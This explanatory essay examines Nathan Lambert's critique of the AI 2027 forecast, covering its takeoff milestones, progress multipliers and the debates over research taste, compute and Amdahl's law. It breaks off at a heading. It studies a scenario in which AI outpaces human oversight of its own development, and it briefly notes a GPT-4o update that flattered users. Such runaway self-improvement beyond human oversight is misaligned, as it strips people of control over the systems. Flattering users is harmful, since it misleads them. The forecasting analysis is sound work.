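# Nathan Lambert's critique of AI 2027: how fast can AI research be automated?

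## What did AI 2027 forecast, and what did Lambert dispute?

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario in which AI goes from clumsy assistants in 2025 to systems better than any human at every cognitive task by December 2027. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, who tops the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the draft as a story. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published it in April 2025 with supplements that quantified the forecasts. On 30 April, Nathan Lambert, who was then training language models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), replied that AI research was very unlikely to speed up as much as the authors expected.

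In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own design could set off an "intelligence explosion", with each generation arriving sooner than the last. Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe a specific version of this idea in AI 2027, where a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems to help with AI research. The systems first take over the coding, then the rest of the research, including the choice of what to try. After that they improve so far beyond human level that OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the work. AI 2027 calls the stretch from automated coding to vastly superhuman ability "takeoff". In this scenario better algorithms drive most of the takeoff, with little need for extra hardware, which is why it is called a "software-only intelligence explosion".

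### Four milestones and a multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement at the centre of the dispute, divide takeoff into four milestones.

- A **superhuman coder** does all the coding work of AI research at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. It is also cheap: 5% of the company's computing power runs 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers. People still decide which experiments to run.
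- A **superhuman AI researcher** meets the same standard for all of AI research. That includes research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is further ahead again. Its lead over the best human researcher is twice as large, on a logarithmic scale, as that person's lead over the company's median researcher.
- An **artificial superintelligence** has a lead of that kind in every cognitive task.

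Each milestone comes with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster the company's algorithms improve with AI help than they would with humans alone. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI achieves what five weeks would achieve without it.

The multiplier includes the time experiments take to run, so an AI that writes code 100 times faster does not produce a multiplier of 100. It also covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate. When OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 10 in June 2027, its overall progress therefore speeds up only about fivefold.

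A high multiplier also does not mean that progress can continue forever. AI 2027 illustrates this by supposing that ordinary research halves the cost of training a model like GPT-4 every year. A multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times in total, because the AI systems would soon reach the same limits that human researchers would have reached years later.

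The table gives the median estimates of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The estimates in the "human-only" column are for a company that has built each system but may not use it for research, and must reach the next milestone with a fixed staff and fixed hardware.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Forecast time to the next milestone | Date in the scenario |
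|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years | 0.3 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 years | 0.3 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 years | 0.16 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x | – | – | December 2027 |

### Where the numbers come from

The 5x is the most carefully argued of the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times faster, so it takes almost no time, while experiments run no faster than before. They then ask what a laboratory could do with the faster coding. It could give all its chips to one team at a time, since the team would no longer leave them idle while it wrote code (a gain of 1.5x to 3x). It could also redesign experiments to be smaller (1.2x to 2x), catch bugs before they ruin a run (1.2x to 2x) and test more things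 in each experiment (1.1x to 1.5x). Copies of one model share the same blind spots, which slightly reduces the gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply these guesses to get 5.8x and settle on 5x.

The same method gave 417x for the superhuman AI researcher. AI 2027 rejected that figure because it felt too high, and turned to surveys. One estimate starts with a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster. Each of them would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, which cuts the gain to about 7x, based on AI 2027's reading of some informal polls. The estimate then multiplies by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. A reduction for the loss of diversity brings the result to 26x. A second survey led to 24x.

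There is little evidence beyond that point. AI 2027's authors asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher, compared with a company of median researchers. The median answer was 6.25x, with 3.25x for research taste alone. The superintelligent researcher is by definition two such steps above the best human, so the forecast multiplies 25x by 3.25 squared, or about 10, to get 250x. That estimate relies on eight people's impressions of how their colleagues differ, although the system it describes is unlike any colleague they have had.

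The estimates of human-only time combine judgement with a simple rule. For the first gap, AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already has the missing research skills. If it doesn't, engineers might only need to build new training environments, which would take them about two years. Closing the gap might instead require environments that use far more computing power, or a scientific advance, and either would take about five years.

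For the second gap, AI 2027 assumes that total research must grow by a fixed proportion for each fixed gain in ability. It puts the total at 10 years of work when AI matches the company's median researcher and 15 when it matches the best, which is growth of 1.5x. The second gap is defined as twice the gap between the median and best researchers, so the total must grow by 1.5 squared, or 2.25x, from 15 years to nearly 34. The difference gives the estimate of 19 years, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years.

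### How a century becomes a year

Take a round five years for the first gap. If the multiplier stayed at 5x throughout, the five years would shrink to one, or 12 months. But the AI systems improve along the way, and by the end of the gap the multiplier has reached 25x. Kokotajlo and Lifland let it rise exponentially, by the same proportion for each equal step of progress. If H is the human-only time and the multiplier rises from a to b, then

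calendar time = (H ÷ a) × (1 − a/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With H = 5, a = 5 and b = 25 this gives 1 × 0.8 ÷ 1.61, which is half a year. The rising multiplier has turned 12 months into about six.

The formula also reproduces the later rows of the table. Nineteen years of human-only work take 0.3 years as the speedup rises from 25x to 250x, and 95 years take 0.16 as it rises from 250x to 2,000x. For the first row, the formula turns four years into 0.4, and the 15% chance of no gap lowers the median to 0.3. By the human-only medians, humans working alone would need 118 years to get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, compared with about a year in the forecast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, likewise puts the unaided total at well over a century, and notes that the forecast's multiplier for the AI tools of 2025 was only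 1.03x to 1.3x.

Almost all of that compression depends on the multiplier continuing to rise. If it stayed at 5x throughout, the same 118 years would take nearly 24. That would still be a remarkable acceleration of science, though too slow to call an explosion.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are open about their uncertainty. Their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and in December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They chose 2027 for the title because it was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, though their medians were somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they pushed their forecast for the full automation of coding back by a further three to five years. These changes don't settle the argument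 with Lambert, because the takeoff forecast measures from whenever the superhuman coder appears, and a late start is compatible with a fast takeoff.

### Lambert and his objection

Lambert specialises in post-training, the training that makes a model useful and sets its behaviour after it has learned to predict text. In *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he recounts finishing a doctorate at Berkeley in 2022, joining the AI company Hugging Face that May and moving to Ai2 in October 2023, where he led post-training for the Olmo family of open models. He also rallied colleagues for Tülu 3, a 2024 project that tried to post-train the base version of Meta's Llama 3 better than Meta had. While getting Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 finished, he sent 40% more Slack messages than anyone else at Ai2, and he won an award called "The Cat Herder". He left in June 2026 and is now executive director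 of Trillium Labs, a non-profit that works on open research into frontier AI. He has written Interconnects, which covers AI models and how companies train them, since soon after the release of ChatGPT. He discloses paid advisory work for Mercor, which supplies human experts to produce training data, and for the model developer Arcee AI. Both roles began in June 2026, long after his post on AI 2027.

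So he knows firsthand how a team turns a raw model into a useful one, and how much of that work is coordinating people. He has not done it at the scale that AI 2027 describes. His career history includes no staff job at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Manning's *Nathan Lambert*, a profile from the publisher of his textbook, lists DeepMind and Facebook AI among his earlier employers, but TeamDay's *Nathan Lambert* describes both jobs as internships. He admits that Ai2's models were far from the frontier in performance.

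The distance has probably grown. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) describes post-training as having gone from a fairly light process to the main source of frontier progress in 18 months. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) includes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning (training by reward) rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Lambert's field has become central to the question and much harder to practise outside the largest companies.

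Lambert argued against the forecast in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He calls AI 2027 a well-thought-out exercise and describes its core idea as a rise in the speed of AI progress from 2x to 100x within a few years, with experiment time included. He considers this "very unlikely", citing the messy, intuitive side of research and the shortage of computing power inside laboratories.

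Lambert expects AI to be "way better than us" at completing a coding task or finding a bug, and he expects AI research to get easier and go faster. But he rejects an autonomous takeoff, at least for the next few years. He gives no multiplier of his own, so the size of the disagreement is unclear. Someone could reject 100x and still accept 5x. However, Lambert also writes that progress "will not be an obvious acceleration". A laboratory doing five weeks of research every week would be an obvious one, so on that reading he rejects even the first step of the forecast.

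Lambert wrote that his post is in many ways "more a critique of the AGI discourse generally" than of this particular forecast, and much of it is. He argues in one section that companies train towards popular benchmarks, so a steep rise in scores is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it seems, and in another that reinforcement learning will be hard to extend to robots and other real-world systems. Kokotajlo and Lifland could accept much of both arguments without changing their multipliers. He disputes their forecast directly in the section on how machine-learning research works.

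By Lambert's account, AI 2027 expects the productivity of research to reach 2x today's level, then 4x, and later 100x and 1,000x. The first two figures match the story, in which OpenBrain's models double the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027 and quadruple it in March, when the superhuman coder arrives (the supplement gives 5x for the superhuman coder). The other two figures don't match any milestone. The story continues with 10x in June, 25x in August and 50x in September, and the supplement gives 250x and 2,000x for later milestones. The highest of these is double Lambert's highest figure, so he has not exaggerated the forecast. Measuring the gain against today's research is slightly inaccurate, because the multiplier compares research with and without AI at the same point in time, with whatever staff and chips the company would have by then.

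The more serious omission from Lambert's list is the 25x speedup, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reach by assuming an AI as good as the best humans at every part of research, including research taste. Because the list skips from 4x to 100x, a reader could easily conclude that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect faster coding to produce the whole speedup, when they expect it to produce about 5x.

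## Does automating code automate research?

Lambert's direct argument against the forecast is that a model can become excellent at writing code without becoming much better at research. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, answered him point by point in a long comment under the April 2025 post. Greenblatt did not co-write AI 2027, but he calls its scenario "quite aggressive, but plausible" and thinks a rapid software-only intelligence explosion is likely. He therefore defends the forecast's general trajectory while disagreeing with some of its numbers.

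### Benchmarks and the game of Go

Lambert starts with the graphs that make AI progress look vertical, in which the best models score close to zero on a hard new test and more or less solve it 18 months later. These jumps are less startling because laboratories prepare for the tests. Lambert writes in Interconnects that popular tests such as MATH (competition mathematics) and SWE-Bench (repairing real software) are training goals. Companies can't train on the test questions themselves, so they pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical. His examples include FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of very hard questions. Leading models scored 0–5% when these tests came out, and newer models soon passed 20%, possibly with the help of training data in the same format. He concludes that researchers solve a domain when they focus on it, and seldom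 by accident.

Greenblatt saw no conflict with AI 2027 here, and he is right about takeoff, because the multipliers don't rest on any benchmark. Benchmarks matter more for predicting when a superhuman coder will arrive. The AI Futures Project now makes that prediction by extending a trend in the length of coding tasks that models can complete, and concedes that benchmarks are "only a proxy for real-world abilities".

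Lambert argues that AI research has no target as clear as winning a game of Go. Without that difference, his point could help the other side, because laboratories that solve whatever they focus on could focus on AI research. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, trained in an environment that contained only Go, and every game had a winner. A few parts of AI research do have a clear score, such as how many words a model processes per second or its "loss", the size of its errors when predicting text. Lambert says those parts no longer limit progress.

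### A lucky find

Lambert argues that research could accelerate as AI 2027 describes only if it were "entirely bottlenecked by compute efficiency and implementation difficulty". In his experience, researchers spend their time poking around in data, building intuitions and launching "yolo runs", expensive training runs started on a hunch. He thinks AI systems are heading towards rapid trial and error on narrow scores. That makes a model a bit better, but he doubts it would have led anyone to train GPT-3, or to scale up reinforcement learning until it produced o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

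Lambert's own example comes from Tülu 3, Ai2's post-training project. The team found that a small synthetic dataset about following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a "lucky find" and says no one could have reached it through step-by-step optimization.

The project's paper, *Tulu 3* (2024), describes the experiment. The team had GPT-4o take the points of view of many invented people and write requests with checkable conditions, such as an answer of exactly three paragraphs. The team then paired good answers with answers that broke a condition, producing about 20,000 instruction-following examples. It also made similar datasets for mathematics and coding, and added each dataset to the stage of training in which a model learns to prefer one answer over another. Only the instruction-following data raised the average score across all the tests.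 The mathematics and coding data didn't improve scores in their own subjects, and each slightly lowered the average.

As Lambert says, it is hard to predict which data will help, and it can also be hard to tell whether the data helped at all. When the team added the instruction-following set to the best mixture it had tried, the average fell from 62.27 to 61.99. At an earlier stage of training, changing only the random seed moved the average by 0.3 points for the smaller Tülu model and by 2.6 for the larger one.

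But the example is weaker evidence against automation than Lambert suggests. *Tulu 3* reports that the team chose its final mixture by training on many combinations and looking for the highest average score, with some attention to particular skills. Training the smaller model at this stage took ten hours on eight chips, and a superhuman coder could set up hundreds of such trials if it had enough chips. People still had to think of making the datasets, which is harder to automate. Lambert's other example, the GPT-4o update of spring 2025 that made the model flatter its users, supports him better, because the update damaged something OpenAI's scores did not measure. He doubts that AI supervisors could monitor "vibes like this".

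Greenblatt replied that Lambert's objection doesn't apply to the large multipliers, which are for an AI that beats humans at all of AI research, including messy data work and the discovery of new paradigms. In his view, how much implementation holds research back matters mainly for the superhuman coder, for which he expects a multiplier of about 3x, compared with 5x in AI 2027.

This reply is correct about the forecast, but it is true by definition. An AI that is better than people at every part of research is also better at the messy parts. The messiness can still make such an AI very hard to build. In the forecast's terms, Lambert's argument applies to the human-only time between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher.

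### Can a laboratory train research judgement?

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score a model's output. In Tülu 3, a program checked each answer to a mathematics problem, and the model received 10 points for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Research ideas can't be checked this way. Lambert told a reader of Interconnects that models can surely generate better ideas than people if they generate enough of them, but that the ideas are useless if nobody can pick out the good ones. He also suspects that heavy training on coding problems is as likely to narrow a model's abilities as to give it a scientist's perspective.

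Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the same difficulty. They expect AI to automate implementing experiments before choosing them, because code is easier to check and there is more of it to learn from. They give a 30% chance that moving from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher is a scientific problem, perhaps because research is so much harder to evaluate that someone must invent new methods. In that case, they estimate the step would take 2 to 15 years of human-only work.

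Kokotajlo and Lifland also suggest that a model could train by replicating published papers or predicting the results of experiments before they run. A model whose knowledge stops six months ago could try to name the most promising breakthroughs since then. They admit that correct answers for such tasks are hard to obtain, but point out that a company with a superhuman coder must already have dealt with a similar problem, since no set of tests can confirm that code is clean, secure and faithful to what a scientist had in mind.

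Greenblatt adds that a laboratory could test a model's research insight in a small experiment and reward the model if the insight improved performance. He hopes the skill would carry over to larger experiments. He also expects superhuman researchers to solve the wider problem of training AI for robots and other physical systems, even if it would have taken people a long time.

Greenblatt thinks that people working with fixed hardware and no help from AI would need something like 3 to 10 years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, and probably not 30. He compares this with the decade from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom, to GPT-4, which feels to him like a much bigger jump. But he acknowledges that growth in computing power drove much of that decade's progress, and his estimate assumes no such growth, so the comparison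 supports his estimate less than it seems to.

Later evidence fits Lambert's claim about scoring. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that time horizons on easily checked software tasks are around 20 times those on METR's tasks. The post's author had expected a gap of about four times. The author nevertheless came to expect faster progress, partly because models this good at checkable work can already help with AI research.

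### "From compute not ability"

In a short reply to Greenblatt, Lambert rejected the 5x speedup from superhuman coders and said the rest of the forecast depended on it. He called the figure of about five human-only years "not well grounded". Greenblatt agreed, but said anyone who wants to understand the future has to guess at such numbers. Lambert also doubted that the current gains were making models more intelligent in the sense of logic, scientific reasoning and intuition. Greenblatt thought this "might be a big crux".

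Lambert's most radical remark is that "the multiples in research speed are from compute not ability". Taken literally, this contradicts every multiplier in AI 2027. The 25x multiplier depends on more and better researchers getting much more out of the same chips. If speed came only from compute, a lab staffed entirely by geniuses would move no faster than an ordinary lab with the same chips.

This claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Lambert's argument. If progress depends on people with good intuitions betting on the right training runs, then ability matters a great deal, and a lab with better intuitions would gain more from the same hardware. Such intuition is close to what Kokotajlo and Lifland mean by research taste. Lambert could avoid the contradiction by claiming only that a shortage of chips limits how much even excellent researchers can add.

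Greenblatt asked whether Lambert meant that even arbitrarily good researchers working 100 times faster would make little difference, but Lambert didn't answer. They also didn't resolve their discussion of the estimate of 3 to 10 years. Lambert said he agreed with it, but not "for tasks like AI research", which was what the estimate was about. Greenblatt guessed that Lambert was thinking of the time it takes to acquire data, and suggested that superhuman coders could speed that up too, especially if the data were synthetic. Lambert thanked him and said that writing forecasts was not his strength.

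By then, Greenblatt had proposed a clearer question for future arguments: how much faster would research go if AI fully automated the engineering? His answer was 3x to 5x for algorithms and perhaps 2x to 4x for AI progress overall, while Lambert didn't offer a figure.

### The October 2025 predictions

Lambert did offer dates six months later, after a weekend of debating timelines at The Curve, an AI conference. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve*, he predicts that in three to seven years AI will automate the research engineer, whom he defines as the person who implements an idea and compares it with existing methods. He expects tools to do 80–90% of that job within one to three years. Within three to four years, engineers with those tools should be able to test any idea that a frontier laboratory's scientists propose, though people would still have to oversee some of the most complex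 systems.

Lambert doesn't expect AI to fully automate the present role of AI researcher in the next 5 to 10 years, although it might change science so much that the role matters less. He thinks models will be good at combining ideas from two existing fields but "awful" at insights that come from immersion in the latest work. He adds that much of science is persuading colleagues to back an idea, and better tools help everyone competing for that support equally.

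Counting from October 2025, Lambert's range for the research engineer runs from late 2028 to late 2032. Two months later, the AI Futures Project published a model with a median of about 2032 for the superhuman coder. That milestone is stricter than Lambert's because it requires 30 times the speed of the best engineer, but the two sides had come to roughly agree on when AI will take over coding. They still disagreed widely about what happens next. In AI 2027, the superhuman researcher arrives a few months after the superhuman coder.

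Part of the gap comes from Lambert's strict test of automation. He says that to automate a job, an AI must outperform a person who is using the same AI. Suppose a model working alone completes 80 good experiments a week, and an engineer working with the model completes 100. The engineer might complete only five without the model, but still adds 20 to what it does alone, so by Lambert's test the model has not automated the job. AI 2027's superhuman coder has to beat the company's best engineer, which is easier if that engineer works without the model. Lambert uses the stricter test because he thinks a singularity requires removing the human bottleneck altogether.

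The test is a good guide to when engineers lose their jobs, but a much weaker guide to the speed of research. In the example, the company keeps its engineer because the engineer and the model together get more done than the model would alone, so the model fails the test even as research speeds up. A laboratory could reach a multiplier of 5x or more while all its engineers were still useful.

### The two numbers that matter

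The table uses the forecast's own formula to show how much each assumption affects the result. It starts with the earlier example, the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, and repeats the calculation with slower assumptions. These assumptions are illustrative, and Lambert has not endorsed any of them.

| Human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | rises from 5x to 25x | 0.5 years |
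| 10 years | rises from 5x to 25x | 1 year |
| 5 years | stays at 2x | 2.5 years |
| 10 years | rises from 2x to 25x | 1.8 years |
| 10 years | stays at 2x | 5 years |

The last row is 10 divided by 2, which gives five years instead of half a year. Doubling the human-only time accounts for a factor of two, and the lower multiplier accounts for the other factor of five, because a rise from 5x to 25x works out to about 10x over the whole period, compared with a constant 2x.

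The multiplier's starting value matters less than its rise. If it starts at Greenblatt's 3x and still reaches 25x, five human-only years of work take 0.7 years. His range of 3 to 10 human-only years takes 0.4 to 1.4 years. He and AI 2027 therefore differ by months.

However, a constant 2x is a demanding assumption, because it means research gets no faster as AI goes from excellent coder to better than the best human researcher. Only the literal version of "from compute not ability" would justify that. If ability does count, and the multiplier rises from 2x to 25x, a five-year gap requires about 27 years of human-only work, close to the 30 years that Greenblatt considers unlikely. To argue for a slow takeoff, Lambert has to defend either that long estimate or a multiplier that hardly grows.

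The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has since moved somewhat closer to Lambert's view of how the multiplier grows. Its December 2025 model treats research taste as a separate stage after coding, and bases its estimate of how fast AI's taste will improve on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. With Lifland's median settings, if only taste were improving, each doubling of the speedup would take 20% longer than the one before. In the original forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. The project attributes most of this difference to slower improvement in taste. Lifland also set the dates in his personal forecast later than the model's, partly because the model leaves out a possible data bottleneck.

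Lambert has also changed his view. In April 2025 he wrote that AI would not have an easy time with "the data problem". In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) finds it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research within two to three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for current kinds of model. This is a large concession because data was central to his case, though post-training data may prove harder. He still expects this automation to leave the models much the same in nature.

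In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) also accepts that designing and testing experiments will soon go ten times faster, "but not hypothesis generation and intuition building". That seems to exceed the 5x he had rejected, since Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that experiments themselves would run no faster. He avoids this conclusion by arguing that people's understanding will improve only marginally and will hold everything else back.

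Researchers who build these systems disagree about that too. The same post includes an AI-written summary of a podcast with three of them. The host asked when AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said about two years, and Beren Millidge found that plausible. Charlie O'Neill said five to ten years, because researchers would still have to absorb the results and decide which experiment to run next.

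## Do compute, parallel work and company politics cap the speed-up?

Even if a laboratory builds an AI with good research judgement, it has to give that AI chips, find useful work for thousands of copies and fit the results into products that grow more complicated every year. Lambert expects these problems to cancel most of the speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect them to cancel some of it, and have already lowered their multipliers to account for this.

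### Who gets the chips?

In April 2025 Lambert wrote in Interconnects that laboratories were unlikely to "give free rein to billions of dollars of compute" to automated researchers in a data centre. He wrote that every top laboratory is short of chips and uses most of its compute for fairly well-understood improvements to the next model.

He also suggested checking this against how companies divide their compute. If a little more research compute led to extremely rapid progress, companies would put research ahead of serving customers, so a falling share for research would be a sign that he was right. He noted that Meta had trained Llama 3 on only 16,000 of its 400,000 GPUs. But that figure covers a single model's training, so it is weak evidence of how much compute Meta used for experiments.

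In his comment on Interconnects, Greenblatt called the argument "somewhat wild" if the AI researchers are making extremely fast progress. The cost of inference (running a finished model) at a given level of performance was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 each year. AI researchers who made this cost fall much faster would save more compute than they used.

A rough calculation supports him, within limits. Suppose a company starts the year spending on inference at a rate of $10 billion a year. If usage stays constant and better algorithms cut costs ninefold by December, it spends about $4 billion over the year. If AI researchers double the pace of improvement, it spends about $2.2 billion. The $1.8 billion saved would pay for a lot of experiments, but even infinitely fast progress could save at most the $4 billion. Greenblatt did not expect cheaper inference to be the largest return anyway.

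He granted that companies' reluctance to put all their compute into research is some evidence of low returns today. But he thought the returns could change once AI did all the research, and that companies in a race would take whichever route they believed was fastest. Lambert didn't address this point in his reply to the comment. The point is serious because a company has reason to deny its AI researchers chips only if their work isn't worth much, and the two sides disagree about how much that work is worth.

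### The complexity brake

Lambert expects low returns because of the "complexity brake", a term he takes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. His evidence included a study in which patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and then declined. That measure is crude because it counts trivial and great patents equally, and Lambert called Allen's argument "a bit of an extreme case".

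Lambert's own version of the argument is about engineering. He argues that the more layers a system has, the less difference an improvement to any one of them makes. GPT-4 answered every query with one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, while ChatGPT now also needs search, code execution and memory.

The idea came up again in October 2025, when Lambert and Greenblatt had dinner during The Curve. In Greenblatt's summary, Lambert thinks better engineering tools will speed up research, but the difficulty of scaling compute will cancel the gain, so progress will feel linear. Lambert told readers of Interconnects that this was only part of his view. He also expects "an inherent slowdown" as models come to depend on tools, serving systems and products, which he describes as death by a thousand cuts. One reader replied that AI should handle this complexity well, because it automates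 engineering and infrastructure best, and that the bottleneck would then shift to ideas and compute.

AI 2027 also assumes that progress gets harder, since the time humans alone would need grows from each milestone to the next. But the separate model used to date the superhuman coder underestimated this effect. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the model treated an AI that doubled research speed as doubling the pace of software progress indefinitely, ignoring that easy discoveries run out. In his extreme example, an AI with a million-fold speedup would make very little progress if algorithms were already close to their limits. The AI Futures Project corrected this in December 2025. Together with lower estimates of how much early AI tools help, the correction made the forecast date for the superhuman coder about two years later.

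### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert named his alternative in *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects in March 2026. There he sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement (RSI). The loop must be closed, so that models keep producing further models. Each model must bring bigger improvements than the last. And the loop must keep running without losing efficiency.

Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors. But he thinks friction will break the conditions for accelerating progress, and that the gains will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He calls the process "lossy" because the more compute and agents a laboratory adds, the larger the share of their work that is repeated or wasted. He describes three frictions.

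**Automatable research is too narrow.** Lambert's example is autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets agents run experiments on GPUs to lower a single number, such as a model's test loss. Lambert agrees that this works, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful, and he says the best researchers make many ideas work together across many measures. He remembers that people were excited during his doctorate about AutoML, which automatically searched for better model designs and settings, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers soon.

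If he is right, the later multipliers shrink the most. Kokotajlo and Lifland get from 25x to 250x entirely through better research taste, so the multiplier would stay at about 25x if AI matched the best human researchers but never surpassed them.

**More agents bring diminishing returns.** A company may have 10,000 AI workers, but Lambert doubts that it could direct them all at one problem. Agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and they need people to supervise them. He imagines a researcher who moves from writing code by hand to autocomplete, then to an autonomous agent, then to three or four agents at once, with a large gain at each step. Some people could keep 30 or 40 agents busy, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day.

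This example fits the superhuman coder well, because people still choose the experiments at that stage. A superhuman AI researcher would assign its own tasks, although Lambert expects models to run into the same problem "soon enough". Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume steep losses from parallel work, remarking that nine women can't make a baby in a month. Their estimate of 26x for the superhuman researcher includes a factor of 3 from extra copies. If the copies added nothing, the estimate would fall to about 9x.

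**People compete over resources.** Research leaders decide who gets chips and which bets to make, and Lambert expects them to stay in charge of the AI systems however good the models become. He notes that the early gains from AI-run research come from local optimizations that use less than $1 million of compute a day. He thinks a company is unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth of compute for AI systems to run experiments from end to end. He made the same argument in April 2025, but he now says politics "isn't a substantial friction" and has only a minor effect on the rate of improvement.

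He may be conceding too much. The largest single gain in AI 2027's estimate for the superhuman coder comes from temporarily giving all the chips to the most important team. Every other team would have to give up its chips whenever the leadership asked, which is where Lambert expects trouble. Without that gain, the estimate drops from 5.8x to about 2.7x, slightly below the 3x that Greenblatt expects.

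### Amdahl's law

Lambert illustrates the limits of parallel work with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a share p of the work can be sped up, and that share runs n times faster, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

If n is unlimited, the last term disappears and the slow part limits the speed-up to 1 ÷ (1 − p). The table uses this formula to show how much of a 40-hour week could remain at human speed under three of AI 2027's multipliers.

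| Speed-up | Share that must speed up | Time left at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 80% | 8 hours |
| 25x | 96% | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 250x | 99.6% | about 10 minutes |

Ten minutes a week leaves little time for meetings, let alone for waiting on a training run. Steve Newman, who commented on a draft of Lambert's April 2025 post, made this argument at length in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He wrote that Amdahl's law often starts to limit gains when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast, and that AI 2027's speed-ups would require nearly every detail of research to accelerate.

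But Amdahl's law assumes a fixed set of steps, and a laboratory can choose different experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already made this reply in their supplement. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, a simple reading of the law caps the speed-up at 2x. Research could still speed up by more than that, because each experiment would teach the laboratory more.

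Suppose experiments take 20% of research time and nothing makes them run faster. The speed-up is then capped at 5x. If better choices of experiment let one replace five, experiments need only 4% of the original time, and by the same reasoning the cap rises to 25x.

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what a much larger speed-up, of 2,500x, would take. A laboratory could get there by choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times more from each, avoiding bugs that would have ruined half of them, and running each with a twenty-fifth of the compute. The essay says any one of these would be a remarkable achievement. They may also work against each other, since the laboratory could easily learn less from a smaller experiment.

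Newman objected that AI research consists of many different activities, and that better choices can't make up for slowness in all of them. Greenblatt answered with a thought experiment about pure mathematics, which needs hardly any compute. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them all 1,000 times faster, he would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster. The variety of tasks wouldn't matter, because the copies could do whatever the originals could. He argued that a superhuman AI researcher can, by definition, also do whatever human researchers can, so only a shortage of compute could hold it back. Newman accepted that he had applied Amdahl's law mainly because he misunderstood the milestones. He still had doubts about the estimates of how long humans alone would take, especially for the earlier stages.

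So the law is a good guide to the superhuman coder, which leaves the choice of experiments to people, and a poor one to anything with better research taste. How hard compute limits such a system depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra chips. METR (2026) describes a standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, that allows a good deal of substitution. Applied to coding, it is

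output = (code)^s × (other work)^(1 − s)

where s is the share of time that researchers spend on code. If s is one half and a laboratory produces 100 times as much code, output rises tenfold. Amdahl's law would allow less than 2x.

METR says the AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption about labour and compute. The historical evidence for it is mixed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 2014 to 2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. The two are substitutes in one version of their model, but when the model accounts for the growing scale of frontier models, they are complements, so more of one is little use without more of the other. None of the data came from a laboratory whose researchers were mostly AI.

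### What AI 2027's authors say about compute

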